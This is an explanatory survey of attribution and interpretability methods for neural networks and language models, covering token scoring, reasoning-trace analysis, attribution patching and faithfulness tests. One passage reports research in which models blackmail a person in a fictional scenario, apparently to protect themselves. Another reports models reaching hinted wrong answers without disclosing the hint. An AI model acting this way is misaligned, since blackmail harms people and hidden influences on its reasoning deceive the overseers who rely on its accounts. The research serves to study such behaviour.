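The token scores satisfy completeness, so they add up exactly to the difference between the two values of F. Tokens with positive scores supported the response, and tokens with negative scores counted against it.

This is the idea behind DeepLIFT, extended to the operations in a modern language model. Products need their own rule because attention weights and values both change between the runs. DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each factor by the other factor's average over the two runs. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and a value from 0 to 4, so their product rises from 0 to 3. The value gets 0.625 × 4 = 2.5 of the credit and the weight gets 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which add up to 3. A phrase such as "the author of the play" can therefore get credit for changing the attention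 weights.

The total is measured, but DeltaTrace divides it partly by convention. When the network multiplies three inputs, their shares depend on which two it multiplies first, as they do under AttnLRP's product rule.

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on Qwen3-8B, using 1,243 examples that Pan and colleagues had released. The examples cover 13 tasks, such as finding facts hidden in a long text, following a chain of variable assignments and solving mathematics problems. The main measure is the deletion score, computed here from F instead of a class probability. (The papers call it "RISE", which here is the name of a metric and not of the masking method.)

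DeltaTrace had the lowest deletion score on 10 of the 13 tasks. FlashTrace was ahead on the other three, the "multi-query" tasks, which ask for the values of two, four or eight keys hidden in the text. For some tasks, the researchers also measured how much of the known evidence was in the top 10 percent of tokens:

| Task | Deletion score, FlashTrace | Deletion score, DeltaTrace | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace |
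|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query, 2 keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46% | 67% |
| Multi-query, 4 keys | 0.113 | 0.145 | 40% | 47% |
| Multi-query, 8 keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 8% | 14% |
| One key with 8 values | 0.183 | 0.116 | 20% | 25% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – |
| Questions needing several facts (MoreHopQA) | 0.128 | 0.070 | – | – |

On the multi-query tasks, DeltaTrace finds more of the evidence than FlashTrace but has worse deletion scores. With eight keys, both methods miss most of the evidence. DeltaTrace needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and took about as long as FlashTrace in a comparison on 16 examples.

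### Does the deletion test favor DeltaTrace?

The deletion test masks tokens with the end-of-sequence token, which DeltaTrace also uses as its baseline. The test therefore starts and ends at the same two prompts that DeltaTrace compares, and DeltaTrace's scores add up to the total drop that the test measures. FlashTrace and AttnLRP don't use this token, so the test may favor DeltaTrace. The blurred baseline for images raised the same concern.

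Walker and Ewetz's results suggest that using the same token as the deletion test isn't enough for a method to do well. They also masked text with the end-of-sequence token in their deletion tests, and compared underlying methods that did and didn't use it. Integrated gradients did poorly with this token as the baseline. Replacing sentences with the token did well, but so did ReAGent, which replaces words with another model's predictions. With CAGE on Qwen3-8B, sentence replacement and ReAGent scored 0.230 and 0.233 on MorehopQA, and 0.154 and 0.149 on the arithmetic problems.

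DeltaTrace is more closely tied to the deletion test than any of these methods, so it probably still has some advantage there. The evidence-recovery results support DeltaTrace better, because that measure doesn't involve masking. DeltaTrace found the most evidence on all ten of the retrieval and variable-tracking tasks. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine facts from several articles, AttnLRP was slightly ahead, finding all the supporting sentences in 87.5 percent of cases compared with 85.4 percent for DeltaTrace. Repeating the deletion test with a different replacement, or with the tokens cut out, would show how much of DeltaTrace's lead depends on the shared token.

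### Averaging over possible tokens

A method can also avoid choosing a replacement token. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) do this in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, from May 2026. Their score for a prompt token is

log [ p(answer | prompt) / Σ_w p(answer | prompt with w) × p(w | rest of the prompt) ],

where w runs over the whole vocabulary. A left-to-right model doesn't directly give the probability of a token based on the text that follows it, but Bayes' rule does. The probability of w is proportional to its probability after the preceding text, times the probability of the following text if w is there.

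For example, suppose only two words could fill a position, and the answer has probability 0.6 with the actual word and 0.2 with the other. If both words are equally likely to fill the position, the average is 0.4 and the score is log 1.5, or about 0.41. If the actual word has a 0.9 probability of filling it, the average is 0.56 and the score is only 0.07. As with other methods that use realistic replacements, a word gets little credit if the rest of the prompt makes it predictable.

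A negative score means the answer would be more likely, on average, with other tokens in that position. In one prompt, part of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model gave a confused answer. When the researchers used the probabilities to choose a replacement, "Sentence", the answer became more coherent. But they tested only seven short prompts on eight small models. The sum also requires an evaluation for every vocabulary entry at every position, which would take a lot of computation for long prompts.

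### Images and conversations

When a prompt contains an image, attribution methods divide credit between the image's patches and the words of the question. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) shows that existing methods favor the words. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, but FlashTrace's ten highest-scoring tokens were all text, including punctuation.

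VTRACE adds up all paths through the generated text, as CAGE does. In one picture, a police officer's cap was important to the answer. Direct attribution ranked it 164th of 176 patches, following the strongest path ranked it 51st, and adding up all paths ranked it 2nd. VTRACE then rescales the image's scores using the effects of masking the whole image, all the text, and both. If masking them lowers the response's log-probability by 2, 6 and 7 respectively, the Shapley values are 1.5 for the image and 5.5 for the text, so the image's patches together receive 21 percent of the total.

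Across six sets of visual questions, VTRACE had lower (better) deletion scores than all seven methods it was compared with. Most of the gain came from the paths. Removing them raised its average deletion score from 0.187 to 0.273, while removing the rescaling raised it only to 0.200.

In conversations where a model calls external tools, *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an answer back to earlier turns, including the tools' results. It scores each sentence and gives each turn the score of its strongest sentence.

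### Influence, support and truth

A high score means that a passage made the model more likely to give its answer, not that the passage supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the first relation "contributive" and the second "corroborative". If a model wrongly concludes from the sentence "Sales did not rise until 2020" that sales rose before 2020, that sentence should have a high score even though it contradicts the answer. A passage that fully supports the answer can score near zero if the model learned the fact in training or another passage repeats it.

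The scores also don't measure whether the answer is true. A method can identify what drove a wrong answer just as well as what drove a right one. Yuan and colleagues found that VTRACE's deletion scores were almost equal on correct and incorrect answers, at 0.171 and 0.176.

Checking whether the sentences support the answer requires a separate step. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the sentences that ContextCite had ranked highest and asked it whether they showed that its answer was correct. On two sets of 1,000 questions, this distinguished right from wrong answers better than asking the same question with the full context. Attribution narrowed down what the model had to read, but the model still had to judge whether the sentences supported the answer, and it can misread a sentence again.

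## What does attribution reveal about how a model reasons?

Attribution can identify which inputs mattered without showing how the model used them. Suppose a language model answers "42" to "17 + 25". Changing any of the four digits should change the answer, whether the model adds the numbers column by column or has memorized the sum, so an attribution could look much the same in both cases. Some methods cannot detect such differences by design. Integrated gradients must give the same scores to two networks that compute the same function by different steps. Shapley values are the same for AND and OR when both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0 for each.

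In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that input attribution helps with triage, debugging and first audits, but isn't enough on its own to explain a model's internal computation. They consider studying a model's internals necessary for tasks such as finding intentions that its outputs hide or verifying that it lacks a capability, since behavioral tests can only confirm that one is present. But studying internals takes far more computation and researchers' time, and it often uncovers only some of the mechanisms behind a behavior.

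Attribution can reveal more about how a model reasons if it scores the steps of a written reasoning trace or the activations inside the network instead of the prompt.

### Resampling a step

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence of a reasoning trace affects the final answer:

1. Keep the trace up to the sentence, and have the model write a new sentence in its place and then the rest. Do this 100 times.
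2. Have the model write 100 continuations that follow the original sentence.
3. Discard the runs from step 1 in which the new sentence is too similar in meaning to the original.
4. Compare the final answers using the KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is an answer's share of the runs without the sentence and q is its share of the runs with it.

For example, if the model answers "19" in 80 percent of the runs with the sentence and 40 percent of the runs without it, and "20" in the rest, the sentence scores 0.4 log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

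Bogdan and colleagues analyzed 20 traces that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek wrote for ten hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or questioned an earlier step had more effect on the final answer than sentences that calculated or recalled facts. An older technique, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer, ranked calculations highest. A calculation may enable the model to answer, but the model would often have done that calculation anyway once it had chosen a plan.

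In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, giving 20. In sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal and then to binary, which led to the correct answer, 19. The first digit needs only three binary digits because leading zeros don't count. In the resampled runs, the share of correct answers fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then rose sharply at sentence 13. Forced answers don't show this turning point, because at sentence 13 the model has stated the plan but not yet carried it out.

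### Masking a step

Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its effects through later sentences. To find direct links between sentences, Bogdan and colleagues kept the trace fixed and blocked all attention to one sentence in every layer. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later token and averaged the changes within each later sentence. In the binary-digits trace, sentence 32 states the number's decimal value. Blocking attention to it strongly affected the predictions in sentence 46, where the model decides to check that value, and in sentence 59, where the model confirms it.

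The masking and resampling scores correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. For sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should make up more of the total, it was 0.34. The two methods measure different effects, so they can't agree perfectly. But masking gives the model an out-of-distribution input, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the disagreement may be error.

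### AttriCoT

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, remove steps instead of masking them. Their method, AttriCoT, needs only the log-probabilities of a stored response:

1. Divide the prompt and the response into units, such as sentences.
2. Remove one unit and run the model on the remaining text. One run gives the log-probability of every later unit, which AttriCoT averages over the unit's tokens.
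3. Repeat this for every unit.
4. For each unit of the response, fit a linear model that predicts its log-probability from which earlier units are present. The weights are the scores.

A text of 150 units has more than 11,000 pairs, but AttriCoT scores them all with about 150 runs.

Take the problem in which Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2. The average log-probabilities might be:

| Removed unit | "12 − 2 = 10" | Answer "10" |
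|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| "3 × 4 = 12" | −1.3 | −0.2 |
| "12 − 2 = 10" | – | −2.1 |

The first step has an influence score of 1.2 on the second step but a direct score of only 0.1 on the answer, while the second step scores 2.0 on the answer. With one removal per unit and no penalty on the weights, the linear model fits perfectly, and each weight equals the drop in log-probability when its unit is removed. AttriCoT therefore has the same weakness as leave-one-out when information is repeated. A variant that also removes random pairs of units takes twice as many runs and improved the results only slightly.

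Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using five datasets of mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. They removed the highest-ranked units, up to 20 percent of the earlier text, and measured how far the log-probability of a later unit fell. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they report a gain over masking of up to 15 to 30 percent, but their detailed results show a wider range. AttriCoT did 19 to 69 percent better than the masking method described in Bogdan and colleagues' paper, but only 3 to 19 percent better than the version in Bogdan and colleagues' code, which omits a logarithm and works better. Compared with that stronger version, AttriCoT did 9 to 21 percent better on three of the other datasets and about the same on logic puzzles.

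This test suits AttriCoT because it measures the kind of drop that AttriCoT's scores estimate, whereas the masking scores measure changes in the model's whole prediction. Still, both methods did far better than asking a language model to rank the units. On GSM8K traces from one of the 8-billion-parameter models, the best of these rankings scored 136, compared with 231 for AttriCoT and 196 for masking.

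In AttriCoT's scores, the prompt's relative influence was high at the start of the response, fell as the reasoning developed, and usually rose again between halfway and 80 percent of the way through. Wei and colleagues think the model may be checking its answer against the question at that point, but they have not yet tested this.

### Fixed and resampled traces answer different questions

AttriCoT and masking keep the trace fixed, so they measure how much a step contributed to the words that actually followed it. Resampling measures how the outcome would change if the model had written something else. A step can matter in one sense and not the other. Removing "3 × 4 = 12" makes the stored line "12 − 2 = 10" much less likely, but a model free to continue would probably work out the 12 again and still answer 10. Conversely, sentence 13 of the binary-digits trace changed the outcome, but deleting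 it may hardly affect the later text once the conversion it proposed is written down.

A fixed trace is better for explaining a particular response that a user has read, while resampling is better for finding out whether a step affected the result. Resampling also requires much more compute. An average trace in Bogdan and colleagues' study would need more than 14,000 continuations, while AttriCoT needs one run per unit and generates no text.

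Even resampling can miss the effect of an idea if the model brings the idea back later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the trace. The test was a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a person, apparently to protect themselves. Across four models, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed what the models did. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. Someone who read only a single trace could easily have concluded that self-preservation was the motive.

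Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. Handwritten edits have a similar problem to gray squares on photographs, because the model would be unlikely to produce such text itself, so its response may be weak evidence of how it normally reasons.

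In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B, and collected 40 traces that reached the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first part of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the trace. The increase was usually gradual, so the hint had influenced many small decisions along the way. For instance, the word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30 percent less often when the model had seen a hint.

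### Reasoning after the answer is settled

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (June 2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They cut off each reasoning trace after every sentence, added a phrase that makes the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence, defined as the probability of the most likely next token. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, that rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the model tended to settle on its answer abruptly.

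The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. A 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. The text after the boundary often expressed doubt or rechecked earlier work, but the model's confidence in its answer stayed high.

Scalena and colleagues then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for a set of competition mathematics problems, and forced the model to answer. For changes before the boundary, they kept only the text up to the boundary. For changes after it, they kept the whole trace. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same:

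| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The researchers call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. That claim is too strong, because changing half of the numbers in this text altered the answer in 28 percent of runs (second row). The model does use the later text, even though the text rarely changes the answer when left alone.

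The method also relies on forced answers, which miss turning points such as sentence 13. In the binary-digits trace, the commitment boundary would probably fall where the model calculates 19, although the plan in sentence 13 had already made that outcome likely. The boundary therefore marks when the answer becomes available, which can be later than the step that determined it. Scalena and colleagues also excluded traces where the model could answer correctly without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5, so their percentages apply only to problems where reasoning helped substantially.

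Detecting when a model has settled on its answer can save computation. Scalena and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognize this point from the model's activations, and stopped the reasoning there. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, some of which they had used for training, a cautious setting kept 98 percent of the accuracy and saved 26 percent of the reasoning tokens, while a less cautious setting kept 89 percent and saved 39 percent.

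### Attribution patching

Attribution can also score parts of the network itself. The reference experiment is activation patching, which uses two prompts that differ in one respect. A model should continue "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the second sentence begins with "Mary gave" instead, it should continue with "John". The analyst runs the model on the first prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from the second prompt, and measures how the target score changes. A component might be a single neuron or an attention head, which is one of several attention operations a layer performs in parallel.

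Activation patching takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a,

where a is the component's activation on the first prompt and a′ is its activation on the second. This is gradient times input with a hidden activation as the feature and the second prompt as the baseline, except that the sign is reversed because the activation moves toward the baseline. The scores show which components matter, but finding out what each one computes takes further experiments.

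The estimate fails when the gradient changes between a and a′. For the saturation function f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), moving a from 2 to 0 lowers the score by 1, but the estimated change is 0. Moving a from 0 to 2 raises the score by 1, but the estimate is 2. Averaging the gradient along the path between the two values corrects both estimates.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describe a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients, averaging the gradients at several points on the line between the two prompts' embeddings. Each point provides gradients for every component, so the method remains fast. Averaging reduces the error but doesn't guarantee the right answer, because moving the whole input changes all the activations at once, whereas activation patching replaces only one.

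### How accurate is attribution patching?

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) included an early check of estimated effects against measured ones for the connections between components. The estimates accounted for only 27 percent of the variation in the measured effects and were, on average, about twice as large.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error in attribution patching to how later layers respond to the change, rather than to the component itself. They correct the estimate by adding ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the target score. For f = a² and a change in a from 1 to 3, the gradient gives an estimate of 4 and the correction adds 4, which gives the true effect of 8. For large changes, they divide the path into several steps and correct the estimate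 for each one.

The following table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Here, integrated gradients follows the path of each component's own activation:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Second-order correction, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
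| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | – | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | – | 48.7 |

Both methods nearly eliminate the error on the names task, which uses sentences like the one about Mary and John, but not on the fact-recall task. Errors in attribution patching can distort rankings. One head in GPT-2 has the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th.

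Zhang and Wang left out integrated gradients for the largest models because it would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task. Even a one-step second-order correction takes one forward and two backward passes per head. Activation patching measures the head's effect exactly with one forward pass, so the correction is hard to justify for a head that the analyst could patch instead.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, and still needs little compute. This helps, for example, at normalization steps, where the gradient estimate is inaccurate. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward layers on the names task, the correlation between the estimates and activation patching results rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, and the analyst has to choose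 suitable propagation rules for each architecture.

Attribution patching can be accurate on one model and inaccurate on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with activation patching on models that control robots. For one model, the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.946. For another, when the instruction's direction changed, attribution patching predicted a large positive effect, but the measured effect was negative.

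Analysts can also use a few exact measurements to improve the remaining estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small, representative sample of components and add the median error to every unchecked estimate. If the errors in the sample are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.4, for example, they add 0.03. They use the remaining computing time to patch the components with the largest estimated effects. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

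Zhang and colleagues also tried learning each component's typical error from some prompts and using it to correct the component's average effect on other prompts. This reduced the error by 75 to 79 percent on fact recall, but increased it by 52 percent for one model on the names task.

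## How can one test whether an attribution is faithful to the model?

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model does, whether or not it looks plausible to a person. This is hard to test because nobody knows the correct scores. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, if we knew which features mattered to the model, we would not need to estimate them.

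An attribution can look wrong because of the model, the attribution method or the test. Suppose a heatmap for a photograph of a boat highlights the water. The model may rely on the water, or it may rely on the boat and the method failed to show this. If we cover the water with a gray patch and the output stays the same, the method looks wrong, but the patch itself may have added misleading evidence.

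Many early researchers judged heatmaps by their appearance or by their overlap with boxes people had drawn around the object. Khakzar (2023) objects in *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation* that such tests penalize a method for correctly highlighting features that the model uses but people do not. Other tests avoid this problem by changing the model, removing features, or building a case where the correct attribution is known.

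### Randomizing the model

An edge detector outlines the objects in a photograph without using any model, and its output looks much like some heatmaps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a method whose maps do not depend on what the model has learned is no better than an edge detector for debugging the model. They proposed two tests:

- **Random weights.** Replace the trained weights with random ones and compare the maps before and after. In the main version, they started at the output layer and worked down until no trained weights remained.
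- **Random labels.** Shuffle the labels of the training images, and train a new network until it fits more than 95 percent of them. This network can only memorize, so its maps should differ from those of a normally trained network.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested an Inception v3 classifier trained on ImageNet photographs and smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing. When random weights replaced the trained ones, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized.

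Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In one example, a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores had changed. Adebayo and colleagues compared the old and new scores using rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When they ignored the signs, the maps remained similar by this measure.

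The bird remains visible because both methods multiply by the input. For example, if four pixels have values (0, 0, 5, 4), a gradient of (3, −1, 2, −1) gives products of (0, 0, 10, −4), and an unrelated gradient of (−2, 4, −1, 2) gives (0, 0, −5, 8). The signs are opposite, but both maps highlight the last two pixels and leave the others blank.

The results for random labels were similar. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The digit was still recognizable in the maps from integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

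In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of multiplying by the input by leaving that step out. Without it, the integrated gradients maps for Inception looked random by the time randomization reached the third layer from the top. For a BERT model that classified film reviews, randomization changed the scores completely with or without the multiplication. Embeddings have no visible outline to preserve, and summing over an embedding's entries to get one score per token lets positive and negative values cancel.

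The poor result for integrated gradients therefore comes largely from how its maps look for images. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing the maps with and without the multiplication. But without it, the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

### Why some backward rules ignore the later layers

Guided backpropagation fails because it approximately reconstructs the input image, whatever the class. Nie and Zhang analyzed it in a convolutional network with random filters. About half of the filters respond positively to any given patch of the image, and each of these resembles the patch slightly, so the average of enough of them looks like the patch. Guided backpropagation keeps only these filters and only the positive signals from the layer above, so it computes roughly this average for every patch. In the plain gradient, the signals from the layer above have random signs,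 so the filters cancel out and leave noise.

The effect depends on each filter covering only a small patch of the image. A random convolutional network with 64 filters produced a clearer picture than a network with 70,000 hidden units that each took the whole image as input.

Training changes which patches appear in the map. The first filters typically learn to detect edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map regardless of class. Nie and Zhang altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that a trained network classified it as a busby, a type of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map hardly did.

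In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found a related problem in several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. Some rules pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. After many such multiplications, the resulting pattern of relevance tends to depend little on the starting relevances.

Suppose each layer has two units. The first passes 60 percent of its relevance to one input and 40 percent to another, and the second does the reverse. Relevance that starts entirely at the first unit goes from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.4), (0.52, 0.48) and (0.504, 0.496) over three layers. If it starts at the second unit, it ends at (0.496, 0.504), so two classes with evidence in different units would get almost the same map. With shares of 1.5 and −0.5, the relevance goes from (1, 0) to (1.5, −0.5) and then (2.5,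 −1.5), so the difference between the two values grows.

The alpha-beta rule has this problem when it gives negative contributions no weight, and the gamma rule behaves the same way when γ is very large. In two large image classifiers, Sixt and colleagues replaced a late layer's relevances with random numbers and propagated them back. For nearly all the modified rules, two different sets of random numbers produced almost the same map. The exceptions were DeepLIFT, in which positive and negative relevance influence each other, and the basic LRP rule, which equals gradient times input in these networks.

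A common compromise uses the basic rule in the final dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. With this compromise, the final layers of one of the two classifiers could brighten or darken broad areas of the map but not change its details. The compromise did not solve the problem in the other classifier.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked these failures partly because most benchmark photographs contain a single object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. They also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. In Sixt and colleagues' own tests, the maps still did not change when the last layer was random, so the main conclusion stands.

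### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the random-weights test can reject a good method. Because a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, a correct map for a trained network would probably highlight the digit, and a correct map for a random network might too.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image from a random one:

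- **Half digits.** The network has to decide whether the bottom half of a digit is missing.
- **Digits with shapes.** Some pictures also contain a rectangle or a circle. One network identifies the digit, and another identifies the added shape.
- **Pairs of photographs.** Each image combines, for example, an espresso and a baboon. The label always comes from the first group of objects, so the network should ignore the baboon.

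On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the examples with shapes and pairs of photographs, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

This result is compatible with the theory. A network trained to detect shapes probably has different filters from one trained to recognize digits, and guided backpropagation reflects those filters. Nie and Zhang, and Sixt and colleagues, object that its maps hardly depend on the later layers, which determine the class. Guided backpropagation may therefore show which features a network has learned to detect in general, but it is a poor guide to why the network assigned an input to one class rather than another.

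Yona and Greenfeld also note that passing the test may mean very little. A method that turned the network's weights into a meaningless pattern of colors would pass, because the pattern would change with the weights.

### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Removal tests check whether the features with high scores affect the output. The deletion and insertion scores in earlier sections do this by removing or restoring features in order of importance. A low deletion score and a high insertion score are better.

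Two related measures, common for text, use only a set of top-ranked features:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top features)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top features)

High comprehensiveness means that the output depends on the chosen features, and low sufficiency means that those features are almost enough to produce it. The two can favor different attributions. Suppose the output is (x₁ OR x₂) + 0.5x₃, and all three features are 1, so the output is 1.5:

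| Top-ranked feature | Output without it | Comprehensiveness | Output with only this feature | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Neither ranking x₃ first nor ranking x₁ first is simply wrong, since the former gives better comprehensiveness, because x₂ can replace x₁, and the latter gives better sufficiency, because x₁ alone produces more of the output.

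All four measures also inherit the problem that an input with missing parts may be out-of-distribution.

### ROAR: removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve that problem with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the average color.
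3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and repeat this five times.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better attribution.

Hooker and colleagues tested a network that classified 76.7 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they removed 90 percent of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.5 percent. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

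They compared the attribution methods with two controls that do not use the model, a random ranking and an edge detector. On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal. Averaging over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, did not help. Two variants did far better than random. One averages the squared scores from the noisy copies, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the scores. Squaring the scores without using noisy copies made the basic methods only slightly better than random.

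ROAR does not detect the class-insensitivity described above. Sixt and colleagues note that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation do equally badly on ROAR, although only guided backpropagation largely ignores the later layers.

### Does ROAR test the model or the data?

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the attribution describes, but they argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing baselines, instead describes ROAR as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the data set.

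Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12 without retraining the model, but when they retrained it, accuracy did not fall until they began to remove the four informative features. They took the second result as correct.

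But all 16 features also contained a shared disturbance. The best linear model uses the 12 uninformative features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it, much as the model x₁ − x₂ did in the first section, so removing those 12 features harms its performance. A retrained model doesn't need them, because it can cancel the disturbance using only the four informative features. ROAR correctly showed that the 12 features were unnecessary for predicting the label, but the original model did use them.

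*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves that an attribution can improve its ROAR result while losing all its information about the model. In a simplified version of the paper's example, two pixels are independently black or white, and the label depends only on the first. Suppose a badly trained model relies on the second pixel. A faithful attribution ranks that pixel highest, so ROAR removes it, and a retrained network still predicts the label perfectly. If an attribution always ranks the first pixel highest, whatever the model, ROAR removes that pixel instead. The retrained network can then only guess, which gives this attribution the better result.

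They then looked for the same effect in real images. Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, because the blur uses only the map. Yet blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered nine kinds of map, three data sets and three levels of removal. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce side effects of removal.

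The likely reason is that blurred maps remove pixels in solid blocks. Isolated missing pixels are easy to guess from their neighbors, but a large missing block can hide a whole object. Song and colleagues demonstrated this on photographs of birds with two kinds of random removal:

| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy after removing scattered pixels | Accuracy after removing one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
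| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

Neither kind uses the model, but the rectangle looks like a far better attribution. This may partly explain why the two variants did well in Hooker and colleagues' tests, since they tended to remove whole objects. It may also help Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse by design. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. On the same small images, accuracy did not drop for integrated gradients or guided backpropagation until 70 percent of the pixels were gone.

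A random ranking of single pixels is therefore too weak a control for a method with smooth maps. A fairer control would remove random regions similar in size and shape to those the method highlights.

### Keeping the same amount of information

Tests for language models can have a similar bias. Some use "soft" removal, in which a token's score, between 0 and 1, is the probability of keeping its embedding. The test sets the other embeddings to zero and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Soft sufficiency keeps tokens with high scores and rewards a small change, while soft comprehensiveness removes those tokens and rewards a large change.

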